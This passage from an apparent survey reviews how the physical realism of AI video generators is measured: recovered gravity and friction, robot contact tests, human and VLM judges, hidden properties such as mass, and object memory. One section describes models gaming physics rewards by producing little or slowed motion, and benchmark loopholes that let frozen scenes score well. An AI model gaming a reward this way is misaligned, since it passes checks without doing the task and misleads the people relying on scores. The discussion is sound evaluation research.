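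They also tested whether four VLMs can spot broken physical relations. They showed the VLMs real recordings and clips from a physics engine, some of which contained deliberate errors, such as a long pendulum that swings faster than a short one. The best VLM was right 66% of the time and the others between 50% and 55%, where guessing would give about 50%. These low scores are a strong reason to measure the relations directly rather than rely on a VLM to judge them.

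### Recovering gravity, viscosity and friction

Measurements in real units are possible if the experimenter controls the scene. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, calibrate the camera, place a checkerboard of known size in the background, and keep all motion in a plane parallel to the camera at a known depth. A curve fitted to an object's positions then gives its acceleration $a$ in metres per second squared. For a falling object this is gravity itself. For a block sliding down a ramp of angle $\theta$, it gives the coefficient of friction:

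$$\mu = \frac{g \sin\theta - a}{g \cos\theta}$$

For a steel ball of radius $r$ sinking through a liquid at a steady speed $v_t$, the viscosity follows from the densities of the ball and the fluid:

$$\eta = \frac{2 r^2 (\rho_s - \rho_f)\, g}{9\, v_t}$$

On real recordings the procedure gave 9.78 m/s² for gravity, against a true value of 9.81, and 1.22 pascal-seconds for glycerine, against 1.2. Errors of this size are negligible next to those of the video models. The following values come from computer-rendered scenes that the models had to continue:

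| Model | Gravity, dropped objects (m/s²) | Gravity, thrown objects (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 9.81 | 9.81 |
| Cosmos-1 (autoregressive) | 10.8 ± 2.9 | 7.4 ± 1.2 |
| Cosmos-2.5 | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 3.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5.8 ± 2.6 | 4.6 ± 3.7 |
| Wan 2.2 | 1.2 ± 2.6 | 0.1 ± 1.0 |
| CogVideoX | −0.2 ± 2.4 | 0.3 ± 1.6 |

In Cosmos, gravity changed from one rollout to the next even when the object and trajectory were the same, a variation hidden by the respectable averages. An engineer could correct a simulator whose gravity is always 20% too strong, but no fixed correction works when the value changes every time.

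The last three models in the table start from a single image, while the Cosmos models start from a short video that shows how fast objects are already moving. A low value for the single-image models may therefore reflect slow motion rather than weak gravity. Wan 2.2's average for dropped objects matches a correct fall played about 2.9 times too slowly. WorldBench penalizes this slowdown and ratio tests would not, so the better test depends on whether the user needs accurate timing.

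Upadhyay and colleagues found that models also make unusual materials behave too much like average ones. They tend to make honey too thin and plastic too rough. Most models gave rubber more friction than plastic, but they ranked most pairs of liquids by viscosity little better than chance.

### Contact, solidity and shape

Many errors that matter in robotics involve no numerical constant. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni et al., 2026) measures five kinds of these errors in generated robot videos: objects that move without contact (such as a cup that slides before the gripper reaches it), objects that vanish or multiply, solid objects that pass through each other, robot parts that bend (such as a finger that bends in the middle), and rigid objects that change shape.

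The test for bending robot parts is the closest to a classical residual. A rigid link can move and turn but can't stretch, so one rotation $R$ and one translation $T$ should account for the motion of every point on it. The program reconstructs the link in three dimensions, finds the rotation and translation that fit best, and measures what is left over for each point, relative to the link's length $L$:

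$$r_i = \frac{\lVert R\,x_i + T - x_i' \rVert}{L}$$

Here $x_i$ is the point's position in an early reference frame and $x_i'$ is its position later. The score is the 90th percentile over the points, taken at the worst frame. Using the percentile limits the effect of a few bad tracks, and the worst frame is used because a link may bend only briefly.

The other four tests combine geometry with a VLM. For solidity, the program reconstructs both surfaces and selects the frames where one object may have entered the other. Google's Gemini then examines those frames. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a clip with a violation gets a higher violation score than a clip without one, where guessing gives 0.5. Gemini's AUROC on solidity rose from 0.781 with 16 evenly spaced frames to 0.894 with the frames selected by geometry. Much of the VLM's weakness on this test came from evenly spaced frames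 missing the relevant moment.

RoboProbe averaged 0.894 against human labels across all five violations, and the best VLM without measurements averaged 0.828. The false lift on the fruit table would pass all five tests.

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 25 physical dimensions that include depth, shape, shadows, velocity, momentum and melting. Specialised vision models compute 17 of these numerically, a VLM judges four, and the remaining four combine both methods. Six generators, each tested with and without a starting image, scored 48 to 61 out of 100 on motion and persistence, but only 19 to 30 on mechanics and conservation laws. A starting image raised the mechanics score for three generators and lowered it for the other three.

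PVBench also provides the most direct comparison between measuring physical behavior and asking a VLM to score it. On the same physical dimensions, the numerical scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for the VLM's scores. The VLM gave the highest possible mark 74% of the time, so its scores do little to distinguish good clips from bad. The numerical scores agreed much less with human ratings on some individual dimensions, with correlations of only 0.125 for object permanence and 0.240 for continuity of motion. Each of these figures is rough because there were only 15 clips per dimension.

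### Where the measurement goes wrong

Every step after the third depends on finding the right object. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the robot's mask covered the apple it was holding, so the program could not compare the apple between frames. A second AI agent in their system checks the masks without seeing the scores and can trigger a repair. For the contact test, the system repaired the masks in 52 clips, and the AUROC on those clips rose from 0.791 to 0.923.

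A less visible risk is the confidence threshold that a detector uses to decide whether to report an object. When Chen and colleagues raised this threshold from 0.10 to 0.50, the correlation between the program's scores and human ratings fell from 0.601 to 0.132. Most clips still received a score, and the share that the program could measure dropped by less than five percentage points, so checking only how many measurements succeeded would not have revealed the problem.

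Missing measurements cause a related problem. In the hardest task of the Last Exam, floating ice melts and releases a stone, which sinks. The water level should fall, because the stone displaces its weight in water while the ice holds it up but only its volume once it sinks. All eight models got a physics score of zero. But the program generally gives zero when it runs but can't measure the quantity, and most clips in this task also failed the consistency screen. The zeros therefore show that no model staged the experiment successfully, but not that any model made the water rise.

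Camera perspective can make a correct video appear to violate a physical law. If the camera views a 45-degree throw from 30 degrees away from a direct side view, the apparent range shrinks to 0.87 of its true value while the height stays the same. The ratio of height to range becomes 0.29 instead of 0.25, and with the task's error scale of 0.10, a correct throw scores 0.72. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested the effect of camera movement by adding artificial pans to real recordings. Most test scores barely changed, but the score on the projectile test, which only checks which ball lands farther away, fell from 1.00 to 0.42 with a 10% sideways pan.

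Researchers usually make measurement easier by staging the scene with a fixed camera, a side view and visible marks. Gao and colleagues redrew their first frames and rewrote their prompts until pilot clips showed what the measurement program needed. Staging makes the measurements cleaner but the results less general, since few everyday scenes look like a physics demonstration. PVBench has a harder subset with robots, clutter, hidden objects or moving cameras, where physical scores were on average 7% lower for clips generated from text and 11% lower for those generated from an image. Some of that drop may come from the measuring tools, which also work less well on such scenes.

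Even when the tracking is good, the choice of threshold affects whether a clip counts as a violation. RoboProbe falsely reports violations of physical laws in 8% to 18% of real demonstrations, depending on the type of violation. Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same clips they report results for, so the rates are better for ranking generators than for estimating how often each one fails. For Cosmos3 Nano, RoboProbe found solidity violations in 30% of clips, while people found them in 10.5%.

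Finally, some laws leave too little trace in the picture. Momentum is mass times velocity, and a video shows only the velocity. The Last Exam deals with this by stipulating two balls of equal mass, one of them at rest, and testing whether the speeds after the collision add up to the speed before it:

$$e = \frac{v_{1,\text{after}} + v_{2,\text{after}}}{v_{1,\text{before}}} - 1$$

Now suppose the moving ball passes through the other one. Its speed doesn't change, the second ball stays at rest, and the residual is zero. A solidity test would catch this, so it helps to run several tests on the same clip. But no combination of tests can recover a mass that has no visible effect. Principia estimates the masses of its hanging cubes from their size, assuming they have the same density, which is safe for cubes cut from one piece of wood but rarely safe for other objects.

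### When a measurement becomes a training reward

A video model can learn to maximise a score that a program computes. The model generates clips, the program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring clips more likely. According to Gao and colleagues, NewtonRewards, a method that Le, Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds this score, or reward, from measurable stand-ins for physical quantities. The advantage is that the reward doesn't depend on the taste of a human or AI judge.

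A model may raise its score without getting the physics right, and the easiest way is to generate very little motion. For example, under a reward for constant acceleration, an object that never moves has a residual of zero because its acceleration is zero in every frame.

Existing benchmarks have loopholes of this kind, although they weren't designed as rewards. In one task of the Last Exam, a board tilts until two blocks of different mass begin to slide, and both should start at the same angle. If neither block moves, the rules give a physics score of 70 out of 100. Six of the eight models averaged less than that. WorldBench's friction formula reduces to $\mu = \tan\theta$ when $a = 0$, so a block frozen on a 20-degree ramp gives a coefficient of 0.36, which is within the accepted range for wood. A robot that stands still for the whole clip breaks none of RoboProbe's five rules.

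One remedy is to give no reward unless the video shows the experiment taking place. For the charged balls, Gao and colleagues set the physics score to zero if the balls don't separate. In Principia, the program averages how well each movement matches the expected direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gives zero to any clip that averages below 0.8. This filter ignores how far the object moves, so a slight downward drift could pass it. The sliding test also requires both blocks to cross a line at the bottom of the ramp, which a drifting block never reaches. A reward needs to check both the direction of motion and whether the event was completed.

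A model can also raise its score by generating slow motion, because slower movement is easier to keep smooth and ratio tests don't penalise it. Including an absolute quantity in the reward, such as the time a fall from a known height should take, would prevent this. It also makes sense to evaluate the trained model with different trackers, scenes and human viewers. Otherwise a rising score may only mean that the model has learned to produce motion that scores well with one particular tracker. Similarly, NeuS-V scores were poor evidence that repairs guided by NeuS-V had worked.

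Yang and colleagues suggest using RoboProbe's metrics as rewards but haven't tried it. The metrics wrongly flag up to 18% of real demonstrations, so using them as rewards would push a model away from some motions that real robots make.

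## Human and AI judges of physical realism

*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated clip in which a paper towel dissolves in a liquid instead of soaking it up. Any viewer can see the mistake, but no simple equation gives a residual for it. The same is true of smoke, dough, cloth and most of what hands do in a kitchen. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that one instruction and one starting image can lead to many plausible videos, so comparing a clip with a recording of a real event doesn't settle whether the clip is physically correct. For most written descriptions, a person or an AI model therefore has to watch the clip and judge it.

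### How people rate clips

Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PhyGround*, had people rate 2,000 clips that eight video generators made from 250 prompts. They first added an expected outcome to each prompt. For example, they extended "A ball rolls across a table" to say that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. Without that ending, a ball that slows down and stops would also be correct, so the clip would test very little.

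Each rater completed a short training module and then saw about 13 clips in random order, without knowing which generator had made them. Raters scored each clip from 1 to 5 on three general qualities (whether it matched the prompt, whether events came in a plausible order, and whether objects persisted) and on two to four of 13 physical laws. The laws are narrow enough that the flow of a liquid and the conservation of its volume get separate scores, because a stream can look right while the water disappears. Lin and colleagues then removed raters who gave constant scores, copied scores from one question to the next or differed too much from everyone else, which left 352 of 459.

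Two random halves of these raters ranked the eight generators almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 across splits. Individual raters agreed much less. Two people who had scored the same pair of clips agreed on the better one 73% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance. The averages are therefore good enough to rank generators, but one person's verdict on one clip is weak evidence, and a robot tester often needs a verdict on one clip. Averages from a small panel are also less reliable. The two best generators both scored 3.28 out of 5, but with only 20 raters, a generator's score typically moved by 0.20 points, more than the gap between first and third place.

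### How often people find something wrong

In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) had 90 people with science or engineering degrees look for physical glitches in 12,718 generated clips. Five generators made the clips from the first frames and captions of real videos. Two of the annotators independently reviewed each clip, recording each glitch's category, its time to a tenth of a second, and what was wrong. A third, more senior annotator settled disagreements. The annotators found at least one glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips, which show the view of the person doing the task.

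Zhang and colleagues chose source videos with clear physical interactions, so these rates apply to demanding scenes. A clip also counts toward them if it contains even one glitch. The experts annotated only generated clips, so the percentages don't measure how often the experts would have reported a glitch in real footage.

A separate experiment did include real footage. Sixteen untrained viewers watched an equal mix of real clips and generated clips that the researchers knew to contain clear glitches, and said whether each looked physically realistic. The result is a statistic called Youden's $J$:

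$$J = \pi_{\text{real}} - \pi_{\text{generated}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of clips that the viewers accepted as realistic. A viewer who accepts every clip or rejects every clip has a $J$ of zero. Depending on the generator, people reached 25% to 37% on third-person clips and 48% to 62% on first-person clips. The best of ten AI critics reached 19% and 10%, respectively. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74% of the third-person clips with glitches and 90% of the first-person ones.

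People were clearly better than the AI critics at judging physical realism, but untrained viewers were still not very good at it. For example, if they accepted 90% of the real third-person clips, they must also have accepted 53% to 65% of the clips with clear glitches.

### Asking a VLM narrow questions

The simplest AI judge is a VLM that receives the video and the prompt and returns a score from 1 to 5. When Pothiraj and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores correlated at 0.38 with people's overall ratings. Their own method, PQSG, splits the judgment into yes-or-no questions.

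1. A VLM reads the prompt and writes questions about objects ("Are there two pillows?"), actions (does the grabber release the ball?) and physics (do the pillows compress when the ball lands?).
2. It links the questions in a graph, so that a question about the ball's landing depends on the ball being there and being dropped.
3. A VLM watches the clip and answers one question at a time, first in free text and then as yes or no.
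4. If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no, and the VLM never sees them.
5. The score is the share of questions answered yes.

When GPT-5.5 answered the PQSG questions, the correlation with human ratings was 0.48. Removing the graph lowered it to 0.44, and replacing the narrow questions with three broad ones lowered it to 0.40. When people answered the same PQSG questions, the correlation rose to 0.80, so the questions are good and most of the remaining error comes from the VLM misreading the clips. Pothiraj and colleagues tested this directly on 444 questions about 30 clips. GPT-5.5 answered 88.4% of the object questions correctly, but only 63.4% of the action questions and 64.6% of the physics questions. VLMs had similar trouble with the broken physical relations in Principia, and in the Last Exam a VLM matched human rankings less often than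 the measurements did.

Lin and colleagues found a larger benefit from narrow questions, at least for average scores. People scored the fluid laws 3.57 on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them 1.86 when asked directly, and 3.29 when the prompt listed two or three specific things to look for under each law. The improvement was smaller for solid bodies, from 1.76 to 2.29, compared with a human average of 2.95. Also asking for written reasoning helped on some laws and hurt on others.

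Like human ratings, VLM scores are more useful in aggregate. *WorldJen* (2026) describes a VLM judge that uses questions written for each prompt and ranked six video generators in the same order as human raters did. However, six generators of clearly different quality are not hard to rank, and a judge could get the order right while misjudging many individual clips.

### The default answer is "plausible"

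In one of Pothiraj and colleagues' examples, smoke shoots sideways out of a burning piece of paper, but the VLM describes it as rising with a slight drift. Smoke usually rises, so the VLM could have given this answer from general knowledge without using the video. Such language shortcuts can also make a VLM look better in tests than it is.

In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models the multiple-choice questions from an earlier benchmark, Impossible Videos, without the videos. GPT-4o got 51% right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The options gave it enough of a hint, because four of the five in each question described something implausible. The researchers' own test set, ImplausiBench, has 150 real videos and 150 generated ones that start from the same frames but contain a visible violation. Each pair shares one question with three plausible options, three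 implausible options and "None of the above". The researchers rewrote the options when a model did well without the video. This lowered GPT-4o's score without video to about 22%, still somewhat above the 14% expected from guessing.

They also had VLMs explain in their own words whether each video was plausible, and people marked the explanations:

| Model | Correct on implausible videos | Correct on real videos |
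|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 84.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, before fine-tuning | 3.3% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.0% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, fine-tuned with TRAVL | 52.7% | 47.3% |

The original LLaVA-NeXT classified nearly every video as plausible, so it scored extremely well on real videos but was useless as a judge. TRAVL is a way of fine-tuning such a model to follow motion, which many VLMs lose track of because they encode each frame separately. It tracks small patches of the picture from frame to frame and adds layers that let the model compare patches on the same path. This helped much more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same videos, but both kinds of training made the model more likely to reject real videos. The TRAVL version caught 84% of the implausible videos and wrongly rejected 43% of the real ones when asked a plain yes-or-no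 question.

How serious that is depends on how common violations are. If 10 clips in 100 contain a violation, this judge would flag about eight of them along with 38 good clips, so fewer than one in five of the flagged clips would contain a violation.

### Skipped frames

A judge cannot detect that an object vanished for a single frame if it never processes that frame. Reka, an AI company that develops multimodal models itself, tested for this with its own benchmark, *PhysicalRealismBench-U*, released in June 2026. The benchmark has 1,300 clips rendered in a physics engine, most of them in pairs that show the same scene with and without one inserted violation, such as an object that vanishes, passes through another or starts moving for no reason. A program inserts the violations, so the correct answers are known exactly without human annotation.

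The main score is an F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of violations correctly reported, $FP$ the number of false reports and $FN$ the number of violations missed. A report counts as correct only if the VLM also identifies the right object and the right frames. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 60.1%.

To test whether VLMs process every frame of a video, Reka printed a random number on each of a video's 120 frames and asked the models to list the numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 72% of them and Qwen3.5-plus recovered none. Both got every number right when they received the frames as separate images. Gemini also got every number right from the video when the numbers were consecutive, which suggests that it filled in the ones it hadn't read.

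Sending more frames, the obvious remedy, has helped little. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human ratings of 800 generated videos of robots and human hands. GPT-5.5's correlation with the ratings was 0.620 at two frames per second, 0.618 at four and 0.620 at eight. GPT-5.5's 60.1% on Reka's benchmark also came from individual frames, so the VLM still makes many errors when it receives everything it is asked to judge.

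A VLM judges physical realism better when it is given measurements. When Reka supplied the objects' positions in each frame as text, Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score on unexplained movements rose by 141%, although the video already showed the same positions. This suggests that the model could reason well enough about physics but couldn't extract the motion from the pixels. The gain is probably an upper limit for generated clips, where a tracker has to estimate the positions and sometimes gets them wrong. Gemini also judged solidity better on generated robot clips when RoboProbe used geometry to choose the frames. *AxE* (2026) describes a VLM judge that receives visual evidence from a segmentation model and agrees with people 87% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.72. Both figures are for the judge with this evidence, so they don't show how much the evidence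 helped.

### Clean pictures

A sharp, well-lit clip can distract from bad physics, and sometimes the scoring scheme itself rewards it. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), fifteen trained annotators scored clips from 1 to 5 for reasoning $s_r$, consistency over time $s_c$ and beauty $s_a$, which the total combines as

$$S = 0.4\,s_r + 0.3\,s_c + 0.3\,s_a$$

A beautiful clip in which the wrong thing happens, with scores of 2, 4 and 5, gets the same total of 3.5 as an ugly clip in which the right thing happens, with scores of 5, 3 and 2. An AI judge tuned to match these totals would learn to rate the two clips equally. This may suit a film-maker, but image quality is a very poor guide to physics. On Ma and colleagues' robot clips, MUSIQ, an automatic measure of image quality, had a correlation of only 0.08 with human ratings of physical correctness. Asking about physics and appearance separately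 avoids the problem, as long as nobody combines the scores afterwards.

### Judges trained on human ratings

A research group can also collect human ratings and fine-tune a VLM to reproduce them. For *WorldModelBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) gathered about 67,000 labels from 65 people on clips from 14 generators. Each vote consists of eight labels: one for how far the clip followed the instruction, two for picture quality, and five for whether it broke particular physical laws. A two-billion-parameter VLM trained on these votes made 9.9% fewer errors than GPT-4o. However, Li and colleagues trained the judge on 12 clips for each prompt and tested it on the rest, so it had already seen every prompt, with clips from most of the same generators.

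It did much worse on unfamiliar material. When Chu and colleagues tried it on robot videos, its physics scores correlated at 0.30 with human ratings. It picked the clip that people preferred in 25 of 50 pairs in one set and 26 of 50 in another.

Other trained judges show the same pattern. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on about 12,000 robot and hand videos, which raised its correlation with human ratings of physical correctness from 0.38 to 0.65. The best general model they tested reached 0.61. The fine-tuned model's correlation fell to 0.43 on Chu and colleagues' robot videos, and its $J$ on Physion-Eval was only 9%, up from 6% before training.

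Lin and colleagues tested their open judge, PhyJudge-9B, on a generator whose clips it had never seen. Its average scores differed from human averages by 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But this measure compares only averages, so a judge that gave every clip the average human score would have no error. On Ma and colleagues' robot clips, PhyJudge-9B's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with human physics ratings. This was the highest correlation for any existing specialised video judge, but several general-purpose VLMs did better.

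WorldPhy, published in November 2026, compares a trained judge with the newest general models. Four annotators with robotics experience answered seven yes-or-no questions about each clip, six on physics and one on the instruction. Chu and colleagues trained the judge on most of the roughly 12,000 answers, giving extra weight to violations because the model tended to miss them. On 1,400 held-out answers, split roughly evenly between violations and correct clips, the trained judge was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 71.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 66.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

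One of the seven questions is about contact, and its list of violations includes an object that rises while the gripper closes on empty space. This is the closest any of these judges comes to checking for the false lift on the fruit table. The trained judge answered the contact question correctly 69.5% of the time and Gemini 69.7%, so the special training gave no advantage on the question that might matter most to a robot tester. A judge would also need a good camera angle to see that the gripper is empty. If the generated video shows the fingers closing around the fruit, the correct answer is that there is no violation.

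### When judge and simulator share their lessons

Li and colleagues also trained a video generator to get higher scores from their judge. This is circular in the same way as the repairs guided by NeuS-V, so people or an unrelated judge have to assess the result.

Chu and colleagues' ranking of 13 generators has a milder form of the problem, because the judge's training data included clips from three of them, MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.0 and Cosmos 3. MiniMax and Seedance came second and third, but Cosmos came eighth, so there is no sign of general favouritism. The judge also agreed with people's preferences in 38 of 50 pairs from generators it had not been trained on, against 39 of 50 from generators it had. With so few pairs, the comparison could have missed a moderate drop in agreement.

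Shared training data are harder to rule out. VLMs and video generators both learn from large collections of ordinary video, in which smoke rises and a closing hand usually picks something up. If a generator shows what usually happens instead of what should happen, a VLM that has learned the same patterns is likely to rate the video as realistic. Agreement between the two models is then much weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. None of these studies isolates the effect. One could test for it by comparing how often a VLM catches violations inserted by a program with how often it catches the same kind of violation produced by a generator.

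### Correcting for known errors

A judge with known error rates can still be useful for estimating how often a simulator fails. Suppose it flags a share $s$ of clips that contain a violation and a share $f$ of clips that don't. If a share $p$ of a simulator's clips contain violations, the judge will flag a share

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For the TRAVL judge, $s = 0.84$ and $f = 0.43$. If it flags 60% of a simulator's clips, the estimated share with violations is $0.17 / 0.41$, or about 41%.

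Because the denominator $s - f$ is Youden's $J$, the correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. With a $J$ of 10%, like that of the best AI critic on first-person video, an error of two percentage points in $q$ becomes an error of 20 points in $p$. The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same on the new simulator's clips, which is doubtful because trained judges perform worse on unfamiliar videos. A tester should measure $s$ and $f$ again by having people check a sample of clips from the simulator in question. Even then, the formula gives only a rate and doesn't identify which clips are bad.

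### What people can't see

Human ratings are the standard for all these AI judges, so the judges usually won't penalize an error that people can't see. Small quantitative errors are the most common kind. An object dropped from one metre lands after 0.45 seconds. If gravity were 20% too weak, it would land after 0.50 seconds, a difference of little more than one frame at 24 frames per second. Few viewers would notice, but a robot trying to catch the object would close its hand too early. A mark of 4 out of 5 for gravity doesn't help, because it records how wrong the fall looked rather than the size of the error in acceleration.

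Zhang and colleagues note that viewers can only infer quantities such as force and energy from what they see. A rater can see that a gripper touches a fig, but not whether it presses hard enough to hold the fig. A rater also can't judge how far a closed box should slide after a push without knowing what is in it, and a simulator that starts from a single photograph has the same limitation.

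## Physical properties that the picture does not show

A simulator that starts from a photograph of a closed box has to show the box sliding a particular distance when a robot pushes it, even though the photograph doesn't reveal the box's weight. Mass, friction, viscosity and stiffness are often *hidden properties* like this, so a clip can obey every physical law and still contradict the written specification.

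### Two boxes that look the same

Suppose the robot gives the box a short push with impulse $J$, the force multiplied by the time it acts. A box of mass $m$ starts moving at speed $v = J/m$. Friction with coefficient $\mu$ slows it at the rate $\mu g$, so it stops after a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} = \frac{J^2}{2\mu g\,m^2}$$

After an impulse of $J = 1$ newton-second, with a friction coefficient of $\mu = 0.25$, a 1 kg box slides 20 cm and a 2 kg box slides 5 cm. Both clips would start from the same picture, and both boxes would slow down steadily, so a program that measures residuals would pass either one. But if the specified mass is 2 kg, the 20 cm slide is wrong.

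A hidden property is *identifiable* from a set of observations if only one value of it fits them. The photograph is consistent with any mass. The stopping distance determines only the product $\mu m^2$, so a 1 kg box on a much rougher table, with $\mu = 1$, also stops after 5 cm. A recording of the whole slide distinguishes the two cases, because the lighter box starts at 1 metre per second and the heavier one at 0.5. This works only if the impulse and the scale of the picture are known.

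The action also determines which properties matter. If the robot's hand accelerates each box to 1 metre per second and lets go, both slide 20 cm because the sliding distance does not depend on mass.

A simulator given only a picture can't correctly predict how far every box will slide. If it predicts the average for equal numbers of 1 kg and 2 kg boxes, it shows a slide of about 13 cm, which is wrong for both. If it draws outcomes at random, it may get the frequencies right and still be wrong about a particular box. A written description can supply the missing mass, provided the simulator uses it.

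### Stating the property in words

In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether video generators use such descriptions. They took 80 first frames from public robot footage and paired each with a prompt that described the scene as it looked. For 30 of them, they added a second prompt that kept the task but gave a property that the picture doesn't suggest. Ten of these second prompts changed the viscosity of a liquid, eight the surface that the robot wipes, seven the elasticity of an object, and five the mass of something the robot pushes. They didn't say what should happen as a result.

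Four generators each made one clip per prompt. One attempt failed, which left 439 clips, 119 of them with a hidden property. Annotators scored the visible physics of every clip from 1 to 4, and a score of 3 or 4 counts as plausible. For the 119 clips, they also scored from 1 to 4 how well the outcome showed the stated property, and a score of 3 or 4 counts as following it.

| Generator | Mean plausibility, hidden-property clips | Plausible clips | Plausible clips that ignored the property |
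|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI 4.5B Distill | 3.10 | 21 of 30 | 21 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 2.24 | 13 of 29 | 5 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 2.07 | 8 of 30 | 6 |
| Wan 2.2 | 1.53 | 5 of 30 | 2 |
| All four | | 47 of 119 | 34 |

In one scenario, the prompt says that the tea in an ordinary teapot is thick like molasses. All four generators produced a plausible pour, but none showed the tea as thick. Wan's tea ran like water and still got the highest plausibility score.

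MAGI produced most of the 34 clips, but for a different reason. Its robot often hardly moved, and it completed the task in only about 7% of the hidden-property clips. Annotators found these nearly still clips plausible, but a viewer can't tell from them whether tea is thick. Without MAGI, 13 of 26 plausible clips ignored the property. That rate is fairer to generators that attempt the task, although with so few clips the true rate could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

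Only 28 of the 119 clips followed the stated property, and 15 of those were implausible in some other way. In one of these 15, generated by Wan, an extremely heavy tape dispenser stayed in place, which earned full marks for the property, but the robot's hand passed through it. A generator that can't simulate contact would leave a light dispenser in place too. Annotators scored whether a clip followed the property only for clips with a hidden property, so there is no baseline for how often a clip shows the right outcome by accident.

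The matched prompts could provide that baseline if each one had several clips. A tester would measure how far the "heavy" and the ordinary box slide and compare the averages. With a single clip per prompt, any difference within a pair may be chance. Milkey and colleagues therefore compared only plausibility scores across all pairs. Scores averaged 0.28 points lower when the prompt stated a hidden property, but this difference could be chance ($p = 0.085$).

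Ten VLMs had an average AUROC of 0.57 for judging whether a clip followed the property, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding motion measurements raised this to 0.70, little better than the 0.68 achieved by simply giving every clip its generator's average human score.

The 30 scenarios are also harder than everyday ones because they pair each object with a stated property that conflicts with how it looks. A generator might do better with a plain box and a sentence about its weight.

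### Changing the physics and keeping the scene

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physically Viable World Models* that additional ordinary video won't solve this problem by itself, because different physical systems can produce the same recordings but respond differently to a new action. They accept that strong prior knowledge of physics, or experiments designed to reveal the property, can identify the right system.

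To show the problem, test scenes were built in physics engines, with the physics varied while the visible scene stayed nearly the same. In some, a ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of wood or steel, a wall of jelly, or a cup of liquid. In others, a robot arm pushes a wall at different heights and with different friction, or pours liquids of different viscosity. The engine computes the correct outcome for each scene. Three kinds of model were tested.

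GPT-5.5 received a still image and a question about what would happen. When the prompt gave few details, it sometimes answered that the ball wouldn't hit anything. When the prompt specified the ball's material, its release and the collision, GPT-5.5 usually named the relevant effects but often failed to predict the outcome. For example, it predicted that a jelly wall would bend or slide, but the wall toppled. For the cup, it often answered that the water might spill, and in the simulation it did. That answer isn't clearly a mistake, because the image doesn't show the cup's mass or the friction under it, and Thorpe and colleagues themselves want a model to give a conditional answer when the evidence doesn't determine the outcome.

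The video generator LTX-2 failed more visibly. In its clips, the ball and cup moved incorrectly on contact, and the water was unstable.

The third model was V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained to predict an internal representation of future frames instead of the frames themselves. A planner used it to choose the push whose predicted representation came closest to that of a goal image. Thorpe and colleagues ran the chosen motion in a physics engine and found that the plan didn't reliably adapt when the wall was made of concrete. The objective doesn't require the push to be strong enough to move the wall. The results for all three models are mostly descriptions of individual runs, so they illustrate the failures but don't show how common those failures are.

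The proposed alternative is to assemble a model for each question from separate parts: one that estimates the scene, one that estimates hidden properties, one that defines the possible actions, and one that computes the motion with equations, a physics engine or a learned network. An "orchestrator" would choose the simplest combination that can answer the question. For the box, the question may be whether it reaches the edge of the table. If the edge is 30 cm away, the box doesn't reach it with either mass, so the robot doesn't need to measure the mass. If the edge is 10 cm away, the answer depends on the mass, so the robot should measure it or report both outcomes.

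The pouring demonstration shows how such a measurement could work. The robot makes a fixed test pour, and the system records how quickly the second glass fills, when the first liquid arrives, how much spills and how much stays behind. It then simulates the same pour with many different viscosities and uses the best match to plan a pour that transfers half the liquid. The unknown liquid was also simulated, which makes a good match much easier to find than with real honey. Thorpe and colleagues also describe automatic selection of the right parts as an open problem.

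### When the camera looks away

Some properties are visible at first and then go out of view. If a tap fills a glass at 50 millilitres per second and the camera turns away for three seconds, the glass should contain 150 millilitres more when the camera returns. The first frames show the water level and the rate of flow, so the simulator has the information, but it has to store the state of the glass and keep updating it while the glass is out of view.

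*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 360 reference videos. In each one, the target changes in view, keeps changing after it leaves the view, and then returns. A game engine rendered 196 videos, and the other 164 are real recordings of 30 processes, such as pouring powder. Ten generators received the first frame and a prompt, and most also received instructions for moving the camera.

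The main measure is the object reappearance score. A segmentation model looks for the target in each of the $n_R$ frames after its return, and the score adds up its confidence $p_i$ over the frames where it finds the target:

$$S = \frac{1}{n_R} \sum_{i \in \text{found}} p_i$$

HunyuanWorldPlay scored highest, at 0.58, and the other nine generators scored between 0.16 and 0.38. Even a perfect video would score below 1 if the segmentation model's confidence were low, so the ranking is more informative than each score's distance from 1.

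This score only measures whether something recognisable came back. A glass that came back just as full as before would score as well as one that had kept filling. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers a separate set of yes-or-no questions about the object's identity, path and state. On these, LTX-Video scored 57.0 out of 100 and HunyuanWorldPlay scored 55.6.

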